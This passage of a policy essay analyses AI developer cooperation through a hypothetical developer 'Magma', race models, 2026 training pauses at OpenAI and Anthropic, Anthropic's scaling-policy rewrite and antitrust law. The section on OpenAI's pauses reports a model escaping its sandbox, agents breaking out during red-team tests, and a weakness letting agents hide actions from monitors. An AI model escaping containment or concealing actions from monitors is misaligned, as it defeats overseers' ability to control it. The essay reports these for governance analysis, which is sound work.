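Cooperative goals would also change Magma's public goods. Karnofsky hopes that AI will make people broadly more capable and more inclined to care about all beings, now and in the future. Most people would welcome help becoming more capable. But an AI that encourages its users to care more about animals or distant generations is taking a side, which is awkward for a developer that promised to let the world settle its own disagreements. Magma could avoid this by offering such encouragement only to people who ask for it.

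### What should Magma share, and with whom?

In general, Magma should share information that makes others safer and withhold information that makes them more dangerous. It should clearly withhold the weights of a powerful misaligned model, because a careless developer could deploy them with little further work. It should share advice about where security holes usually occur, because even careless developers want to fix those.

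Much alignment research is harder to classify. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a developer may adopt it and move faster. Even a warning can speed up development. If Magma reveals that its AI nearly escaped from a test, it also reveals how capable the AI is, and a rival might decide to hurry.

The same finding can therefore make one developer safer and another more dangerous. Here Magma shares a method that helps with both alignment and capability, and only the cautious developer takes the time to use it for alignment:

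| | Cautious developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it deploys before defences are ready | Rises from 20% to 30% | Rises from 20% to 30% |
| Chance that its system then causes a catastrophe | Falls from 30% to 15% | Stays at 50% |
| Total risk | Falls from 6% to 4.5% | Rises from 10% to 15% |

Sharing with an incautious developer does more than three times as much harm as sharing with a cautious one does good. Magma should therefore share only if it is at least 77% confident that the developer is cautious. A warning that improved safety without speeding anyone up would help whichever kind of developer received it, so Magma could publish it.

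Magma also has to consider whether the developers it tells will pass the information on. If it tells three cautious developers and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them does. A developer with good intentions but poor security may therefore be a bad choice to share with.

Karnofsky wants Magma and the agency to share more with cautious developers than with careless ones, but he doesn't say how they should decide who is cautious. Public statements are weak evidence, since everyone says they take safety seriously. Magma could look at what a developer did when safety required giving something up, whether outsiders can inspect its work, and whether it has reported its own failures. But Magma's leaders will probably find it easiest to trust people they used to work with, and may call a company careless mainly because it is catching up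 with Magma. The agency would have less of a stake in the answer, and it could write down the criteria before anyone knew who would meet them.

When developers share work with rival countries, what they share matters as well as who receives it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risks of cooperating vary between areas of safety research, depending partly on how far the work could advance dangerous capabilities. Two governments that would never exchange training methods might still work together on research that made neither side's AI more powerful.

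### When does sharing prevent a race?

A leader can have selfish reasons to share what it knows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which a selfish leader gives away some of its discoveries because this persuades its rival to stop racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

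The model has two states, one ahead of the other. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. If both states know about a discovery, they split the benefit. If only the leader knows, it keeps all of it. At some unpredictable point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The state that makes it gains in every later period, and the other loses.

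Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to racing permanently. If the agreement holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without doing the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it hands over only what it has already tested.

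Whether they agree to this depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples:

| Leader is ahead by | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| Two discoveries | Would share | Would accept | Bargain |
| Three or more | Would rather keep its discoveries | Would accept | Race |

They call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is very close behind thinks it can win, and a leader that is very far ahead has nothing to fear.

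In the example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, so the leader gains 0.45 per period by keeping one to itself. The states discount the future by 5% per period, which makes this gain worth about 9 today. Losing the race instead of winning it would leave the leader worse off by 5 per period, or about 100 today. When the leader is only slightly ahead, the chance of that loss, together with the extra accidents, is enough to make it share, but at a gap of three the chance is too small.

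Lowering the stakes can prevent the bargain. If losing the race reduces the laggard's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, winning is worth only about 40 more than losing. Whatever the gap, the laggard would then accept the bargain but the leader wouldn't offer it, so they race. This leader shares only because it fears losing, so it has less reason to share when the stakes are lower. In the model of enmity, by contrast, the race became safer when the teams minded less about losing.

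Cooperative goals could replace some of that fear. Stafford and Trager find that if accidents do enough harm compared with the value of ordinary discoveries, the leader will share however far ahead it is. In their model, the leader counts only the harm that accidents do to itself. A cooperative Magma would count the harm to everyone, so it would weigh accidents more heavily and have a reason to share in cases where a selfish leader wouldn't.

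A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but its lead would grow until it no longer needed to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before it happens. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Payments can still work when discoveries come slowly, and sometimes they work where sharing doesn't.

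The bargain can also hold despite some secrecy. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it often won't if accidents would be very harmful or transformative AI is still many discoveries away, because it receives the leader's technology anyway. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to hand one over at regular intervals. This can fail if the leader finds nothing for a long time, because it may have nothing left to give and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

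Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Many other countries objected, and the final version promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers had a reason to agree, because several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. Some historians doubt that the treaty was really a trade of help for restraint. There is also evidence that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek weapons, though signing the treaty made them less likely to start. The risk that help spreads dangerous capabilities could be worse in AI, where a shared discovery may lead directly to the next one.

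The model is less encouraging for Magma. The Goldilocks bargain requires a low chance that the next discovery is transformative AI, because the laggard has to expect a long stream of technology in return for dropping out of the race. Magma expects to finish within a year, so it has little time left to share anything. The bargain would suit developers that are still several years away. Magma also has more than one rival, and if one accepted its technology and dropped out, another that hadn't accepted might take its place.

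### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two developers stopped some of their most advanced work in 2026, which gives some idea of how stopping works in practice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI.

OpenAI paused frontier AI training again in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI tightened its defences, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems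 and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

The pause covered OpenAI's internal use of its best models and some of their training, so its researchers had to do without them. If OpenAI was three months ahead of a rival that kept working, 11 days would have used up about 12% of its lead. That loss matters, but 11 days is short compared with the six months or more of safety work that Karnofsky imagined for Magma.

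During the tests, OpenAI also found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI told them. A cooperative Magma would report flaws like this in the first phase. Reporting this one helped others, but it was also in OpenAI's own interest, since OpenAI used some of the same open-source software.

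Outsiders had less influence over the decision to restart. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had been running again for three weeks. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. AI agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

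OpenAI said its own tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. That is encouraging, but the company chose the tests, judged the results and wanted to resume work. If the evaluators had checked the repairs before 1 October, other developers would have had better reason to believe the pause had achieved something.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the training of its next flagship model from November to January and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Eadicicco (2026) explains in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

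Stopping releases and delaying training affect the race differently. If a company stops releasing models but keeps using them internally, it loses revenue but may still increase its lead. If Magma had unilateral goals, it might do this and describe it as caution. Delaying training slows the next model, so it is better evidence that the company is willing to give up some of its lead.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He said that no security or safety incident had caused Anthropic to delay its next model to January. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company was using the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own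 systems. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments.

Anthropic was also replacing outside software with its own. This protects Anthropic, but unlike OpenAI's report about Brotli, it doesn't help other users of the old software unless Anthropic also reports the flaws or publishes its replacements.

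*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

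The comparison is quite apt. If a new model makes research k times faster, then w days of waiting produce only as much progress as the new model would have made in w/k days. The wait therefore costs the company w × (1 − 1/k) days:

| The new model speeds up research by a factor of | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 1 day | 8 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 45 days |
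| 10 | About 13 days | 81 days |

The rule has little downside while AI helps researchers only modestly. The downside grows as the feedback gets stronger, which is also when people most need time to study the new model. But 14 days is never much of a delay, however strong the feedback becomes.

La Nación describes Anthropic's measures as unilateral, and Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November, too late for a rival to match the original schedule change. Anthropic also decides for itself when the delay ends. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said it could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nobody outside the company can say in advance what would satisfy it. Amodei's September essay suggested firmer conditions for the whole industry. Under the checkpoints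 that NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes, a model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or go on sale. A company could publish checkpoints for its own models without waiting for a law.

Anthropic delayed alone, but it imposed the cost on itself, and a company doesn't need its rivals' consent to slow down, so the delay wasn't unilateral in the sense that matters for Magma. Anthropic would still have gained from consulting its rivals, because another company might have agreed to wait as well.

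Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker, a site openly hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, all four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they couldn't have been a response to it. They do show that Anthropic was giving up time while a strong competitor was moving quickly. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

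### Who pays for holding back?

The company's owners are the most obvious losers. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, but that can't show what would happen if a rival used the time to take its customers.

If customers do leave, much of the company's loss is a gain for its competitors. Suppose a delay costs Magma $4 billion in sales, and its customers spend $3 billion of that on similar products from rivals. The industry as a whole then loses only $1 billion. A developer that cares less about who wins could take some comfort from this, but it would still need enough money to keep up. And if the rivals who gain are careless, their extra sales would fund more dangerous AI.

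Waiting has downsides for staff too. Those who own shares may lose money, and those who wanted to build the most powerful AI in the world may have to fix security holes instead. Some will leave for a company that isn't waiting.

The effect of seeking prestige is harder to predict, because a company can also gain prestige by holding back. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

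In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, staying in first place does less for safety than Anthropic assumes in its strategy, and the company could wait longer.

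Delaying useful technology can harm the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, and a six-week delay put this off by six weeks, about 1.15 million people would die who might have lived. That would be a terrible loss, but on a simple count of lives the delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 7,000. Both the number of deaths and the reduction in risk depend on what other developers do. If a rival releases an equally powerful AI on the original date, patients lose nothing by Magma's delay, but the danger may arrive on the original date too.

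## Can developers bind themselves to cooperate?

A developer that slows down for safety gains more if its rivals expect it to do so again and are willing to slow down too. It can tell them that its goals are cooperative, but a developer with unilateral goals could say the same.

Suppose a rival starts out 50% confident that Magma's goal is cooperative. With invented numbers, its confidence should change like this:

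| What the rival sees | Chance of this if Magma's goal is cooperative | Chance if it is unilateral | Rival's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma says it wants to cooperate | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Magma delays a model by six weeks | 40% | 15% | 73% |
| Magma lets outsiders inspect its training and publish what they find | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The statement is weak evidence because almost any company would make it. Companies also revise their goals. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

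A financial penalty can make a company's promise more credible, provided somebody would notice if the company broke it. If breaking a promise is worth $50 billion to Magma and outsiders have an 80% chance of finding out, the penalty has to be more than $62.5 billion to deter it. If the chance is only 25%, the penalty has to be more than $200 billion. But a company that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage may not care about the penalty, since it might never have to pay.

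Laws reduce the need to know what a rival wants. In its 2019 article on cooperation, OpenAI gave the example of European rules that made electronics companies switch to lead-free solder. A company that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors couldn't sell their products in Europe.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains perhaps the clearest cooperative goal published by any leading developer. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

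A promise like this could make a race much safer even if rivals only half believed it. Suppose Magma leads by 0.2 in the race model, its follower has made the promise, and each company otherwise cares only about its own victory. Magma can cut its safety to 0.2 and stay ahead whatever happens, or it can take every precaution and hope the follower steps aside. The second option is better for Magma if it is more than 20% confident in the follower:

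| Chance that the follower keeps its promise | What Magma does | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cuts its safety to 0.2 | 80% |
| 30% | Takes every precaution | 14% |
| 50% | Takes every precaution | 10% |
| 90% | Takes every precaution | 2% |

The risk is low in the last three rows partly because a follower that breaks its promise still has a safety level of about 0.8 when it overtakes. A follower that ignored the danger might take no precautions.

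OpenAI doesn't name anyone in the Charter to decide when the trigger has been met. Presumably it would decide for itself whether the other project had good values, was careful enough, was likely to succeed soon, and was ahead of OpenAI. Suppose a rival meets all four conditions, and OpenAI has an independent 70% chance of accepting that each one is met. OpenAI would then have only a 24% chance of accepting all four. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks the main problem is that OpenAI never set criteria for judging whether the trigger has been met, rather than that it might change them later.

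OpenAI accepted a firmer test when a business partner's money was at stake. Under an agreement with Microsoft, announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. A similar panel could decide when the condition in OpenAI's Charter had been met.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, asked Amodei about merging the company with Anthropic, and that he declined. But the board approached him during a leadership crisis, not because Anthropic was close to AGI.

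The promise's status in 2026 is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is a new statement of what OpenAI stands for, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that it doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the statement's five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on the company's website later that month, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn it.

The new principles also suggest a somewhat different approach. Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and wants to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If OpenAI and others all helped a single project finish first, that project might end up with the ring. Both approaches could be cooperative, but a rival can no longer be sure which one OpenAI would choose.

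### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a more definite promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out safeguards that the company would need before its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as a commitment to pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had described it the same way when he defended the policy against a critic, and had called the conditions for a pause "very clear".

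The second version had an escape clause. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to act.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or are part of an acceleration in AI progress to roughly twice the previous rate.

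| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
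| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is roughly the situation in late 2026. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. The second commitment is also easy to escape, because it applies only if every relevant competitor qualifies. If there are four and each has an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that they all do is only 41%.

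The first commitment would probably apply to Magma, which leads by six months to two years. But Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead. If Magma had the same policy, led by six months and considered any lead under three months insignificant, it could stop waiting after three months, even if its system was still unsafe.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether its precautions are good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and had approved four more versions by July. Most of the changes were modest, and one gave the trust more power over outside reviews. Still, Anthropic can change the policy by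 itself, even if a rival is relying on it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy, and what critics replied

One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that its tests turned out to be ambiguous. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence of danger and persuade others to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, which meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

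The political climate had also become less favourable to regulation. Anthropic thought a company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models without help. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

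Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The same concern arises in the race model when a leader stands aside for a follower that ignores the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet occurred.

Most critics didn't ask Anthropic to keep a promise they thought was unworkable. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise just before a release. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this made it harder for others to trust the company and for developers and governments to coordinate. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the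 policy bound them. Habryka thinks the company was right to drop the policy but should still be held responsible for having made it.

Thezvi thinks the change does more than clarify the old escape clause, which applied only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic can now be the first to cross one, as long as the conditions for delay don't apply. He expects other companies' behaviour to become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk, and thinks other developers will be less willing to make sacrifices of their own.

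Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and was trying to find the firm commitments that would do the most good in a less promising environment. He argued that the new policy still carried some weight because it let outsiders verify much more. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is only trying it out.

Anthropic has a good case for making its pause conditional, since a pause by one company may do harm if a careless rival takes its place. A conditional promise may also be more credible than an unconditional one that nobody expects the company to keep. But the critics are right that rewriting the policy makes Anthropic's next promise less credible. An outsider who took the company at its word in 2023 would have predicted its behaviour less well than one who assumed it would revise any policy that became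 inconvenient.

Thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. He expects more from the stands companies take when a decision arises than from their promises about the future. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is some evidence for that view, though six weeks probably isn't the extended pause he had in mind.

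### Sharing information, ownership and profits

Developers could back their promises with contracts, shared ownership or outside checks. These arrangements differ a good deal in what happens when somebody cheats:

| Arrangement | What a developer promises | Who checks | What happens if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing agreement | To tell other members about dangers | Mostly the members | They may stop sharing with it |
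| Cross-shareholding | To give each company a share in the other | Shareholders and accountants | Shareholders can sue for their money, but they may not be able to stop a race |
| Merger | To combine two developers | The owners and competition authorities | Staff may leave and start a new rival |
| Windfall Clause | To give away part of any extreme profits | Accountants | A court can order payment if the promise is a binding contract |
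| Embedded evaluators | To give outsiders continuing access | The evaluators | They can object publicly if their contract allows it |
| White House accord | To set up internal teams and hire an auditor | An auditor that the company hires | No legal penalty |

Information-sharing agreements are the easiest to start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced one in March 2025. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very little public information exists about how the sharing works. A breach could be hard to detect, because companies can't easily tell when another company hasn't told them about an accident.

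Cross-shareholding would give a company a financial reason to mind less about losing. Suppose each of two companies owns a fraction x of the other and cares only about money. The winner keeps 1 − x of its profits, and the loser gets x. The loser's enmity is then 1 − x/(1 − x). If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the race model gives:

| Share that each owns in the other | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
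| None | 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.89 | About 78% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 70% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 40% |
| 45% to 50% | Below 0.2 | 0% |

Small stakes in a rival hardly help, and stakes large enough to make the race safe come close to a merger. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, while all three investors also develop their own models. Even a large stake may have little effect if the people running the company care more about prestige or power than about money.

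In a merger, the companies no longer have separate profits to compete for. Goldstein and Salib propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that the United States and China combine a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to avoid a race in which the loser could face annihilation. They think disarmament is unrealistic because it would mean giving up the civilian benefits of AI as well as the weapons. Sharing models looks easier, since copying one costs almost nothing, but neither country could be sure that the other wasn't keeping a better model secret.

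One proposal is a joint company that would recruit the best researchers from two countries, receive both governments' AI investment, and stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the model roughly equally, because a state that could run 10,000 times as many copies might still dominate the other.

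A joint company between two governments would make secret cheating harder, because each would have a chance of noticing if the other's best researchers or a large share of its chips disappeared from the project. It wouldn't rule cheating out, since either government could use what it learned from the company to build something better at home. The proposal would do nothing by itself to protect other countries from the two partners, and it would leave competing developers outside the company.

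The Windfall Clause is aimed at the public more than at rivals. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. As an example, suppose Magma promises 1% of the part of its annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, it would pay:

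| Magma's annual profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% | About $1 |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% | About $45 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% | About $750 |

For example, 1% of output is $1.2 trillion. On a profit of $3 trillion, Magma pays 20% of the $1.8 trillion above that, or $360 billion, plus about $11 billion on the first $1.2 trillion.

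Signing such a contract would cost Magma little while extreme profits still seemed unlikely. If Magma thinks it has a 1% chance of making $3 trillion a year, its expected payment is only $3.7 billion a year. But a competing developer would get none of the money, so the contract would make it mind losing less only if it cared about the people who were paid. Magma could also avoid the large profits that would trigger payment by spending all its revenue on more computers, or by using its AI to gain power instead of selling the AI.

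Contracts of this kind can change too. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall promise would be stronger if the beneficiaries or their representatives had to consent to any change.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company with continuing access to its staff and systems. Rivals could learn more from them than from a single test of a finished model. After Amodei's September 2026 essay, Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

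By November, both companies had begun working with outside evaluators, but it was still unclear how freely the evaluators could publish their findings. If evaluators can't report a broken promise, their work gives rivals no reason to trust the company.

The rules for outside reviews in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are a useful model. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve them. They receive a nearly complete version of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have to protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's behaviour. But a review is required only if the trust requests one, or if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important evidence from the public version of the report. Reviewers also can't stop Anthropic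 from going ahead.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker in most respects. The six companies that signed it can choose auditors they expect to be lenient, and they face no legal penalty if they do nothing. A company could also keep its promises under the accord and race as hard as before. The accord may still be useful if the auditors publish enough for outsiders to notice when a company ignores their advice.

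### When cooperation may be illegal

Competition law can discourage developers from making promises to each other, even ones that would make everyone safer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

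The European Union's rules are similar. Article 101 of its main treaty bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but companies can defend one by showing that it brings enough benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are necessary, and that plenty of competition remains. A pause by all the leading developers could easily fail the last test.

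Felstead analyses American law. The European column here is a rough judgement based on the general rules, since there is no decided case about a pause in AI development:

| What developers do | Risk under American law | Risk under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without any agreement | Low | Low |
| Share safety findings | Usually low, unless they also reveal prices or release dates | Usually low, with the same exception |
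| Test each other's models or do safety research together | Usually low | Usually low, and some joint research is exempt |
| Let a shared auditor trigger a pause by all of them | Substantial, though they could argue for the rule of reason | Substantial |
| Agree to delay models | High | High |
| Agree to limit capability or output | High | High |
| Pause because a law requires it | None | Very low |

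A deployment pact would be legally risky, however much it improved alignment, because its members would agree to keep finished products off the market. Even OpenAI's Charter could create legal problems. As Felstead explains, OpenAI could probably decide on its own to stop competing with another project, because that requires no agreement. But the Charter also promises to assist that project, which would presumably have to accept the help. The two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output.

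Even agreements about safety can break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. Developers should therefore agree only on a minimum level of safety and leave everyone free to exceed it.

Felstead doesn't think most joint safety work would actually break American law. The problem is that companies can't be sure, and an investigation would be expensive even if they won. State governments and private companies can sue as well as the federal authorities. The paper puts forward several proposals to reduce the uncertainty:

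- Congress could expand a 1993 law on joint research, which makes courts use the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times the harm. The law doesn't protect agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses in response to specific safety problems. These pauses would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about dangerous models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a law.
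- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024.
- Developers could describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask in advance how it would respond.

The exemption for sharing information would help developers tell each other about accidents and failed training methods, but its draft wording covers only information and assistance, so it would probably not protect an agreement to delay. New guidelines could come sooner than a law, since Congress is often deadlocked, but they wouldn't stop a private company from suing, and a later administration could abandon them. The exception for temporary pauses is therefore the most useful of these proposals for Magma, but probably one of the hardest to pass.

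In the meantime, each developer could publish its own conditions for a delay, as Anthropic has done. If several developers independently published compatible conditions, they might get some of the benefits of an agreement without making one. They would still need legal advice, because a regulator could see an invitation to collude in a public offer to pause if others do.
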